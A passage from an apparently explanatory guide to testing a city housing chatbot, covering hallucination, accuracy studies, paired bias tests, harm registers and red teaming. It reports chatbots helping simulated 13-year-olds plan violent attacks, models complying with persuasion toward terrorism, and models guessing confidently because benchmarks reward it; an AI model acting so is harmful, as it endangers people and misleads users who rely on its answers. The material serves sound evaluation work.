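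Realistic test cases come from real questions, such as those in the records of the city's advice line. The Open Data Institute built its benchmark, CitizenQuery-UK, around what it calls "citizen queries", questions people ask about policies or services that matter in their own circumstances. A tenant is more likely to write "got a letter on the 3rd saying out by end of month, is that allowed" than to ask for the statutory notice period, and she is likely to leave out the kind of tenancy she has. The test should include messages like hers, with the spelling mistakes left in, as well as questions the guidance can't answer.

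The testers then put these questions to the chatbot through the web page that tenants use, with the same model version, documents, instructions and filter. Testing the model alone would miss the old leaflet and can make a service look less safe than it is. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found that the ChatGPT app performed more safely than OpenAI's API, which other companies use to connect their software to its models. Meta AI's app blocked harmful requests before the model could respond.

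Testers should also record what happens at each stage. Suppose the city tests 500 eviction questions and the model writes 20 wrong deadlines. The filter flags two of these, and the officer corrects one of the two. Nineteen wrong deadlines, or 3.8% of the answers, would have reached tenants. If the city recorded only the final answers, it would know the 3.8% but not that the filter had missed 18 of the 20. To test the officer fairly, the testers have to mix the test answers into her ordinary work without marking them, and make sure none reaches a real tenant.

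Asking each question once is not enough. A language model chooses its words partly at random and companies change their products without much notice, so a city that tests only once could get an unusually good score. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that many answers were reliable, but some chatbots gave old information as current and one abandoned a previously coherent answer. The Open Data Institute likewise found very high variance in all the models it tested.

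Two people should grade the same sample of answers separately, without knowing which version of the chatbot produced them. If they often disagree, the definition needs revising. A second language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct, so someone has to check the automatic grades by hand, including a sample of the answers that passed.

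### Why models guess

A model hallucinates when it makes something up. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace hallucination to both stages of training.

Their account of pretraining compares two tasks. One is writing a true statement, and the other is looking at a statement and judging whether it is true. Any model that can do the first can also do the second, after a fashion: take the probability the model gives to a statement, and call the statement valid if that probability is above a set threshold. So if the model judges badly, it must also write errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

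error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid answers and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text. It is usually small after pretraining.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no pattern from which to work it out, so its judgement of any date is close to a coin toss and the misjudgement rate is near 50%. Two answers are valid, the right date and "I don't know", while 364 dates are wrong, so V/E is about half a percent. By the formula, the error rate is then close to 100%. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but its probabilities would no longer match the training text and δ would be large.

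Models also tend to make errors about facts that appear only once in their training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. For the city, this means a model may be less reliable on local rules. The rules of a small rent-support scheme may appear on only one or two web pages, while national tenancy law fills thousands.

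Post-training should teach a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks on which developers compete reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine graded this way. The tenth gave some credit for expressing uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

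One proposal is to state a confidence target in each question. With a target of t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer gains one point and "I don't know" scores zero. At a target of 90%, the penalty is nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

The effect on a comparison can be dramatic. In this invented case, two chatbots answer 100 questions about deadlines:

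| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without a penalty | Score with a nine-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Chatbot B | 78 | 2 | 20 | 78 | 60 |

Chatbot A scores higher under ordinary grading, yet it would give five times as many tenants a wrong deadline. Kalai and colleagues say the penalty for a wrong answer would ideally reflect real harm, but this is impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the application and its users. The city has one application and knows its users, so it can match penalties to the harm, perhaps with a high penalty for errors about eviction deadlines and a low one for errors about the housing office's opening hours.

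The mathematics is solid for models fresh from pretraining. The argument about benchmarks is weaker evidence, because it shows that developers have an incentive to produce models that guess, but not how much less models would guess if the grading changed. Not all errors come from guessing. Models also repeat mistakes in their training text, as when the housing chatbot accurately copies "30 days" from an outdated leaflet. A test set needs some questions whose answers have recently changed, to find outdated sources, and some that the guidance doesn't answer, to find guessing.

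### How often AI answers about news are wrong

The EBU and BBC study is a good model for an accuracy test because the researchers described their method in detail and used questions that people ask in real life. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", to the free versions of four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash. Copilot and Perplexity did not let free users choose a model, and the EBU could not specify which models they ran.

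271 journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. An inaccuracy counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Project teams checked every significant issue the journalists reported.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. That figure is easy to misread as the share of answers with false facts. It includes poor sourcing, missing context and opinions presented as fact. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation, affected 20% of answers. Separating the criteria changes the ranking of the assistants:

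| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual error, leaving out misquotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini did worst overall but had the fewest significant factual errors. Two cities could therefore reasonably choose different assistants based on the same data if one needs correct deadlines and the other needs links its tenants can check.

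Many of the errors involved outdated facts. In late May 2025, three assistants named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Other errors concerned the law. Gemini told the BBC that it would become illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the new law banned selling and supplying them. The assistants did worst on changing stories and best on simple, stable facts, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Eviction rules stay the same for years and then change on a single day, so testing a chatbot long after the last change may overstate its accuracy.

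The study has some weaknesses. Testers asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary users would do and which could have produced extra sourcing errors. But the broadcasters lifted the technical blocks that normally keep assistants off their sites, which should have helped the assistants. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because assistants compete with them for readers. Hiding the assistants' names guards against journalists favouring one company, but not against them being strict with all of the assistants.

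The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, so the EBU could check for improvement. The share of the BBC's answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but the fall in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be. The assistants also refused fewer questions, down from 3% in the first BBC round to 0.5% in the international study, which fits the argument that developers reward answering over admitting ignorance.

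These rates are for old products. By October 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a newer test by NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. In July 2026, they asked six chatbots with internet access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. Half the questions were neutral ("did this happen?") and half assumed that the false story was true ("why did this happen?"). On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time.

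Six months earlier, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. The two tests used different chatbots and claims, so their similar results can't show a trend. Neither result is directly comparable with the EBU's 20%, because the EBU did not choose questions to provoke errors.

NPR's grading rule would work well for the city. A grader checks whether the answer begins with a correct reply or challenges the false premise, whether it analyses the claim accurately at any point, and whether it reaches the right conclusion. An answer that meets all three criteria is a success, one that meets none is a complete failure, and any other is "muddled", which NPR also counts as a failure. In one muddled answer, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had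 never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

Google objected that questions about propaganda are rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The first objection is fair, so the failure rate applies to those questions and not to everything people ask. Whether the context and links help depends on the reader. Someone researching a news story may well read six paragraphs and follow the links, but a frightened tenant looking for a date will probably stop at the first one she finds. The city should therefore count an answer as a failure if it gives a wrong date above the correct one.

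After the test, NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, and Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google said it had updated some of its responses. Repeating the test with the same questions would show an improvement even if the products handled every other false story as badly as before, so the city should withhold some test questions from its supplier and write new ones after each repair.

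### Paired tests for bias

Bias is often invisible in a single answer, as it was in the scores that Sarah approved one by one. A paired test can reveal it. Testers make two versions of the same case that differ only in the person's group, run both, and compare the results.

The formal idea behind this is counterfactual fairness. A system is fair to a person if its output would have been the same had that person belonged to another group and everything else about them stayed as it was. In symbols,

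For the same person, changing the group from a to a′ should not change the probability of any possible output y: P(output = y if the group is a) = P(output = y if the group is a′).

The definition uses probabilities because the same input can produce different outputs by chance, such as two differently worded summaries of one case. Testers therefore need many pairs, and they should also run some identical cases twice to see how much variation is normal.

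*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used real records to test for this bias. Social workers in England already use language models to summarise long case notes. Rickman, at the London School of Economics, took descriptions of 617 older people's needs from a London council, 361 about women and 256 about men, and had Meta's Llama 3 write a version of each with the gender changed. For example, "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became a sentence about Mr Smith. Software then checked that the two versions had the same number of sentences and that each sentence had the same number of words, apart from words such as "man" and "woman".

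Four models summarised every version at six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma (7 billion) were recent at the time. BART and T5, both from 2019, served as a comparison. Rickman compared the tone of the summaries, how often they mentioned topics such as physical health, and how often they used particular words.

Llama 3 treated men and women alike on every measure, but Gemma used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women. It wrote that a man had a "complex medical history" but that a woman with the same record lived "in a town house". In another pair, the man's summary named his delirium, chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Rickman found only 18 invented diagnoses in about 1.6 million checks, so the difference came mainly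 from leaving out women's problems. A test that checked only for false statements would have passed most of these summaries.

The average difference was modest, with Gemma using about 5% more words about physical health for men. But councils allocate care by need, and a few missing words in a summary could affect how urgent a case seems. Rickman did not test whether social workers made different decisions after reading the summaries, so the study shows that the output was faulty and could plausibly cause harm, but not that it did.

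The study also shows that the measuring tools need testing. Rickman considered three programs that score the tone of a text and first ran them on the original pairs, where a fair tool should give both versions the same score. One scored men and women differently, so Rickman excluded it. The other two both rated Gemma as more negative about men, but their scores barely correlated across the summaries (0.09, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Counting words was more informative because readers can see what the difference consists of.

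A good result for one task may not hold for another. Rickman notes that other researchers found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia material. The models tested are also old by now, so a buyer would have to repeat the test on the model being offered. Rickman has published the code for doing so.

The city could write 400 questions about rent and repairs and submit each one twice, once under a Somali name and once under an English one. Suppose the two answers are equally good in 368 pairs, only the tenant with the Somali name gets a faulty answer in 24, and only the tenant with the English name does in eight. If names made no difference, the 32 uneven pairs should split roughly in half. A split at least as lopsided as 24 to 8 would happen by chance about seven times in 1,000, so the city would have good reason to suspect bias. Comparing overall error rates would make the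 difference harder to see, because both groups get good answers most of the time.

To find out whether Somali speakers get worse answers than English speakers, the testers would translate each question and grade both answers against the same list of correct facts. The translator could make mistakes, so a second Somali speaker should check that both versions of the question mean the same thing.

Paired tests cannot cover some cases in which gender matters a lot to the care someone needs. Rickman, for example, removed records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because swapping the gender would have changed the situation. Paired tests can also miss a false belief about a group that comes up only when someone asks about the group directly. *Same child, different risk*, a study of how models explain childhood obesity, cites earlier work by Omiye and colleagues in which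 four commercial models repeated discredited medical claims about race. The city therefore also needs some direct questions about groups and some unpaired cases, such as a woman asking how to leave a home she shares with a violent partner. Someone with experience of such cases should grade the responses to them.

### Tests for harmful content

For harmful content, testers have to define what the service should do as well as what it should refuse. A tenant about to lose her home may write that she doesn't want to live any more. An answer that encouraged suicide would fail, and so would a bare "I can't help with that" if the city's standard requires the chatbot to give a crisis line and offer a person to talk to. Graders can record whether the chatbot helped with the harm, only refused, or refused and pointed to help.

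The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, made a similar distinction in *Killer Apps* (2026), its test of how chatbots respond to someone planning violence. Working with CNN, its researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys on ten chatbots, which Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists as Character.AI, Replika, Snapchat's My AI, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Meta AI, Copilot, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The model behind each of these products can change at any time. The scenarios included school shootings, religious bombings and assassinations, and the researchers put clues to the user's motives into the conversations.

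Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and My AI refused more often than they helped. Claude was also the only chatbot that consistently discouraged the user from violence, doing so in 76% of its responses. In a summary republished as beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, CCDH says DeepSeek wished one would-be attacker a "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

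Some of the help was information a parent might want for good reasons, such as the layout of a school, but it was harmful here because of what the user had already revealed. A filter that judges each message separately would probably let such a request through, so a realistic test has to use whole conversations. The percentages apply only to CCDH's scenarios and don't measure how often ordinary conversations turn dangerous or how much the answers would have helped a real attacker. Still, a chatbot that helps a 13-year-old plan an attack in every test has a serious fault, however rarely this happens in daily use.

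Slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), the EU's platform for children's online safety, describe a test of GPT-4 and GPT-5 using prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. Researchers found harmful content in 53% of GPT-5's responses and 43% of GPT-4's. This result does not support the assumption that newer models are safer. The ten-point gap could easily be due to chance if each model received 100 prompts, but almost certainly not if each received 1,000.

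Companies also differ in how their models change. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the research group FAR.AI asked models to persuade people on topics ranging from harmless opinions to joining a terrorist group. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had improved and almost never complied on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. FAR.AI points out that leading models refuse blunt requests for help with a crime virtually every time. They would therefore all score close to full marks on a test that used only such requests, and the test would not show this difference.

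Some users will deliberately try to get round the safeguards, so organisations hire people to attack the system first, a practice known as red teaming. The testers vary how they phrase and present forbidden requests, and record how many attempts and how much skill a success takes. They should keep the successful inputs confidential and report them to whoever can fix the weakness. The number of attempts matters because attackers can keep trying. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

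### What a clean test proves

Even if the city runs 300 cases and finds no faulty answers, the chatbot's true error rate could be above zero. A chatbot that gets one answer in 100 wrong has about a 5% chance of giving 300 good answers in a row (0.99 to the power of 300).

When a chatbot passes every case in a test, the number of cases sets an upper limit on its true rate of faulty answers. If that rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate reasonably consistent with the result. The bound is approximately three divided by the number of cases, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 cases it is about 1%, so a chatbot with a perfect score could still give 1,000 faulty answers in 100,000 conversations.

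| Cases with no failures | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Faulty answers possible in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be far lower. If the testers find a single failure in 300 cases, the bound rises to about 1.6%. After fixing that answer, they need fresh cases to test the chatbot again, because they have now fitted it to the original 300.

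The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the testers wrote 30 questions and rephrased each one ten times, the chatbot may get all ten versions right for the same reason. In the worst case they have only 30 independent cases, and the bound is 9.5%. Asking one question every day for ten weeks is a good way to find unstable answers, but it doesn't produce 70 independent cases either.

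The cases must also be representative, meaning they resemble what tenants will really ask, in the same proportions. A clean result on easy questions does not show how the system handles hard ones. Even a representative sample can leave a small group almost untested. If 15 of the 300 questions are in Somali, the bound for Somali speakers is about 18%, however good the overall figure is. The city can test extra questions in Somali and about eviction, report those results separately, and weight them by their real share when it calculates the overall rate. A sample of ordinary questions does not represent attackers, who look for the cases that fail.

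Graders can also miss faulty answers. If they catch only 80% of them, a test of 300 cases in which they find no faults puts the upper bound on the fault rate at about 1.25% instead of 1%. Testers can estimate the share graders catch by mixing in answers known to be faulty and counting how many the graders flag.

The city should therefore choose the number of test cases based on the error rate it will accept. If it will tolerate one wrong eviction deadline in 1,000 answers, it needs about 3,000 cases on eviction alone, all answered without error. Checking that many by hand is expensive, but many questions about deadlines have a single right date that a simple program can check. The city must also retest whenever the supplier changes the model or someone adds a leaflet to the collection.

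## Finding out who is harmed and how badly

In the city's test, 19 of the housing chatbot's 500 answers would have given tenants a wrong deadline. To find out what harm these errors would do, an assessor lists the people the chatbot could affect, works out what each could lose and how, gathers evidence about people as well as the model, and judges how severe each harm would be.

### Listing the people affected

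It helps to start from an answer and follow it outwards. Who reads it, who acts on it, and who has to live with what that person does? Another question finds the people whom no answer ever reaches: whose help will change or stop because the chatbot exists? For the city, the list might begin like this:

| Person | Uses the chatbot? | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant with an eviction notice | Yes | Her home, legal costs, the chance of a hearing |
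| Her children | No | A settled home, perhaps a place at their school |
| Tenant who reads little English | With difficulty | The same, with fewer ways to notice a mistake |
| Tenant without internet access | No | The advice he used to get by telephone |
| Landlord | Perhaps | Rent that a tenant wrongly withholds |
| Flatmate whose debts a tenant describes | No | Privacy |
| Housing officer | Reviews some answers | Time, and her good name if others blame her for errors she never saw |

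Some people are easy to miss because they have reasons to stay out of sight. To identify vulnerable groups, BSR asks who is disadvantaged by laws, social customs or circumstances such as poverty, and who may need to remain hidden. A tenant without legal immigration status may not complain about a wrong answer, because a complaint would draw the city's attention to him. A woman who plans to leave a violent partner may share a phone with him, so he could read her questions. The city could harm both of them without receiving a complaint from either.

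If an assessor cannot safely reach such people, the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which BSR follows, suggest asking independent experts or organisations that represent them. The city could ask a tenants' union and the staff of a women's refuge.

### What each person could lose

Published lists of harms are useful prompts for filling in the last column. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, drew on a collection of more than 1,500 incidents and issues. They sort harms into nine types:

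- loss of autonomy
- physical harm
- psychological harm
- damage to reputation
- financial and business harm
- harm to human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural harm
- political and economic harm
- environmental harm

These are divided into 69 more specific harms. The list is broader than most. Only three of the eight other taxonomies the researchers compared it with covered damage to reputation, and only three covered loss of autonomy. Volunteers tested it by labelling 39 incidents, but nobody outside the working group had tried it when the paper appeared.

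*Potential Harms and Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI* (Ezzell, 2025) sorts harms into four groups: loss of opportunity, economic loss, social detriment, and loss of liberty or life. It also separates harms that are generally illegal from those that are legal but unfair. A landlord's use of a tool that rejects applicants by race is an example of the illegal kind, while the unfair kind includes software that is less likely to find suitable homes for marginalised communities. An assessor who asked only the legal department about harm would probably hear about only the first.

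A single event can have several labels. An eviction is a financial harm, probably a psychological one, and arguably a harm to the tenant's right to housing. If each label gets its own row in the register, one eviction looks like three problems. It is safer to describe the loss in a plain sentence and then add the labels.

Abercrombie and colleagues also mark each harm as actual, if public sources say it happened, or potential, if those sources suggest it is reasonably likely. Before launch, every harm on the city's list is potential. After launch, the city has to look for actual harms itself, because few tenants will know that a chatbot caused their trouble.

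### Seven routes to harm

The same loss can come about in different ways, and the evidence for each turns up in a different place.

| Route | Example | Where the city could look |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a faulty output | A tenant objects on day 20 because the chatbot told her she had 30 days | Late objections at the housing court |
| Over-reliance | The right date is printed on her notice, but she trusts the chatbot and doesn't look | Trials in which tenants see a wrong answer and have a way to check it |
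| Misunderstanding a sound output | A tenant thinks that the conversation was an application | People who say they applied but sent no form |
| Being wrongly left out | The filter rejects a message about a landlord's threats | Refused and abandoned conversations |
| Losing a human service | The city closes its telephone line | People who used to ring it |
| Emotional dependence | A lonely tenant talks to the chatbot every evening instead of seeing friends | Repeated surveys of heavy users |
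| Small effects that add up | Thousands of tenants never hear about a small rebate | Take-up figures for the whole city |

The first two routes often occur together, but a faulty output can harm someone who has not relied on it too much. For example, if a tenant has no other source and the city has told her that the chatbot is reliable, it is reasonable for her to believe its faulty answer.

### Why a good model can leave people no better off

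Many studies that seem to be about harm to people measure only an earlier step, such as whether a chatbot's answers are correct. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of medical research, describes an experiment in which experts and non-experts agreed that only 31% of 94 ChatGPT-4.0 responses to questions about symptoms were correct. The researchers did not measure whether anyone misdiagnosed themselves or saw a doctor too late as a result, so the review treats the finding as evidence of misleading output, not of clinical harm.

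Other studies rely on what people say they would do. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 300 non-experts trusted inaccurate answers from a language model about as much as doctors' answers, and said they were inclined to follow them. People don't always do what they say they would, and another review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that research on using chatbots to assess symptoms rested largely on people's intentions.

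In the Oxford-led study *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people written descriptions of patients, taken from ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, with options ranging from care at home to an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. The researchers also tested the models alone on the scenarios.

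| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. In the conversations, participants often left out important symptoms and did not always pick the right condition when a model offered several, which may explain the result. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

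The second column matters more for harm than the drop from 94.9%, because a patient who calls an ambulance without knowing the name of the illness still gets treated. The gap in that column was much smaller, partly because the models were not very good at that task even alone. The participants were reading about imaginary patients, and someone in pain might describe the symptoms better or worse than they did. All three models are now old, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current products.

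The gap has more to do with how test questions differ from real requests for help than with the age of the models. A test question normally contains everything needed to answer it, while a person seeking help has to work out what is relevant. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the results did not predict how real people would fail.

The format of a test also affects the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) responds to a report that ChatGPT Health had underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The researchers gave 17 scenarios to five leading models, first in the original test's restrictive format and then as messages a patient might write. Accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher with the natural messages, and forcing the models to answer with a letter from A to D caused some of the failures. No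 people took part, so the study corrects how the models were tested but doesn't show what patients would do.

Who uses the model matters too. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 medical students put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases with a language model and 32.4% without one. The students probably knew which details to type in and could recognise a sensible answer. A city that tested its chatbot on housing lawyers might get an equally good result but learn little about how tenants would fare with it.

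In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied people with real appointments and a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Between November 2025 and May 2026, 802 American adults used one of two kinds of chatbot built on it. One led them step by step through preparing for a doctor's visit, and the other had only minimal instructions. People said they felt prepared in 73.8% of survey responses about the step-by-step version, against 57.0% for the other. Doctors who didn't know the study's design rated 67.2% of the step-by-step conversations they reviewed as comprehensive, against 50.6% of the others. Both groups used the same model, so the difference came from the design of the service.

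However, the patients' ratings were not significantly correlated with the doctors' ratings. Patients who felt well prepared had not necessarily had conversations that the doctors thought were good. The city should therefore not take a high satisfaction score as evidence that tenants got sound advice, since a tenant who was given the wrong deadline may be happy with the advice until she gets to court.

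Two other features of the Google study limit what it can show about harm. Every participant had a chatbot, so the study can't show how people would have done without one. The doctors also reviewed only completed sessions, which left out the 42% of conversations that ended early. In a housing service, the people who give up halfway may be those with the most at stake.

The city can run a small study of the same kind. Suppose it gives 300 volunteers a made-up eviction notice and asks by what date they would object. Half can use the chatbot and half can ring the advice line. If 135 of the 150 callers give the right date but only 120 of the 150 chatbot users do, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 15 times in 1,000. If the chatbot by itself gets 96% of such questions right, the 80% success rate of its users shows that some people settle on the wrong date even though the chatbot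 can usually work out the right one. The volunteers should not be facing eviction themselves, and the city should give everyone the correct rules at the end.

### Believing a wrong answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how quickly people notice that a chatbot is unreliable. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model, and could change their answers. The researchers varied how often the model argued for the correct answer. In the first two experiments, it did so in all, half or none of the conversations that built up its track record.

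When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful model, which was always wrong, 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful model 38%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Participants could not tell from the conversations alone which model to trust.

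The experiment was harsher than ordinary life in one respect, because the researchers had instructed the model to argue for false answers. They also chose difficult questions. People in a trial run got 47% of them right, about the same as guessing, so they had little knowledge to help them resist false arguments. People can be in the same position in ordinary life, since most tenants, for example, know little about eviction law.

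Based on these results, the assessor can record how long users take to discover a wrong answer to each kind of question. If a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong opening hours, she finds a locked door the next morning and trusts it less. If it gives her the wrong deadline, she may ask it ten more questions before she learns of the mistake from the court.

Not all studies find that advice from AI changes what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money. This result is a reason not to assume that people act on whatever a chatbot tells them, but it is less reassuring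 about deadlines. A tenant who asks about a deadline doesn't know the answer, so she can't ignore the advice as easily as someone who already knows how generous they want to be.

*Objection Overruled!*, a 2024 study of lay people's views on legal advice, compared answers from GPT-4o and British lawyers on traffic, planning and property law. Lay people favoured the model's advice, even though they could distinguish it from the lawyers'. Here too, the researchers measured willingness to act, on a scale from 1 to 9, rather than what people did.

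### Misunderstanding, exclusion and the loss of human help

Accuracy tests do not measure whether people understand a correct answer, but conversations may contain signs that they did not. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) looked for such signs in real conversations about health and finance, such as people repeating a request or asking for clarification after misunderstanding the AI. In finance, communication was more likely to break down with some kinds of requests for help with decisions, although the risk did not rise steadily as people left more of the judgement to the AI.

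The city could search its records for tenants who ask the same thing three times, which would find people who know they are confused. That search would miss the tenant who believed she had applied for rent support, because she left the conversation satisfied. To find people like her, the city would have to ring a sample of tenants a few weeks later and ask what happened.

People who never start a conversation with a chatbot leave no record. *Enabling access or automating empathy?* (Spencer and Masboungi, 2025) considers chatbots that offer mental health support to women and girls in wars and humanitarian crises, especially survivors of gender-based violence. Users usually need a phone or laptop, reliable electricity and enough literacy to converse. Worldwide, women and girls have less access to digital technology than men and boys, so a service meant for them could miss those who need it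 most.

A chatbot can also reach people whom human services do not. Spencer and Masboungi cite British figures for tools made by the company Limbic, which reportedly increased referrals to specialist mental health care by 15% overall and by 31% among people from ethnic minorities. Supporters of such tools argue that for most people the alternative to a chatbot is no care at all.

The argument is strong where no other help exists, but not where an organisation pays for the chatbot by dismissing the people who used to help. Spencer and Masboungi reject the idea that aid agencies must choose between technology and people. After reviewing research, examining five chatbots and interviewing experts, they conclude that the benefits of therapy chatbots do not yet outweigh the risks in these settings. Their evidence is mostly indirect, because there is little research on chatbots in humanitarian crises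 and they interviewed no survivors.

A housing chatbot is less dangerous than an automated therapist, but the same reasoning applies to the closed telephone line. An assessor should find out who used to call it and why. Some callers may have wanted a date, which the chatbot can provide, but others may have needed an adviser to notice from their voice that something worse was going on.

McElhinney and colleagues also ask organisations to say when a risk could materialise: immediately, in the short term, in the long term or with no clear end. Closing the line takes help away from callers on the first day. A few years later, the experienced advisers will have found other jobs, so the city could not reopen the line quickly.

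### Loneliness and dependence

Some harm comes from heavy chatbot use, whatever the chatbot writes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial of this, run by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics, making nine groups. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

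Across all groups, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the study but also socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because the study had no group without a chatbot. The researchers also note that holidays or the season could have had the same effect.

The differences between the groups are better evidence, because people were assigned to them at random. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, although these advantages faded with longer use. People who discussed personal topics were lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. The effects were small. For example, the neutral voice's coefficient for loneliness was −0.04, on a scale from 1 to 4.

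In the trial's best-known result, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show why heavy use and loneliness were linked. Heavy use may make people lonely, people who are becoming lonely may talk to a chatbot more, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both.

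An average also hides the people an assessor should worry about most. Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, barely more than the minimum, while the heaviest user spent almost 28. If a companion app harms one user in 200, a trial of 981 people would include about five harmed users, too few to move the average much. Providers of such apps should therefore study their heaviest users separately and for longer than a month.

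This route is probably minor for the housing chatbot, since few people would use a chatbot about rent arrears for enjoyment. It still belongs in the register because a tenant who is alone and about to lose her home may come back for comfort.

### Small effects on many people

Suppose the chatbot explains rent support correctly but usually leaves out a rebate worth £10 a month. Each tenant who misses out loses only £120 a year, and few will complain because they don't know the rebate exists. If 5,000 tenants miss out for a year, they lose £600,000 in total.

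Small differences matter more when they consistently disadvantage the same group. Rickman found that care summaries described women's health in slightly less detail than men's. This would mean little in one case, but across a whole council it could shift care away from women. Abercrombie and colleagues allow for this by listing some harms twice, once for a person and once for a population. For example, they class worse health for one patient as a physical harm and damage to public health as a societal harm.

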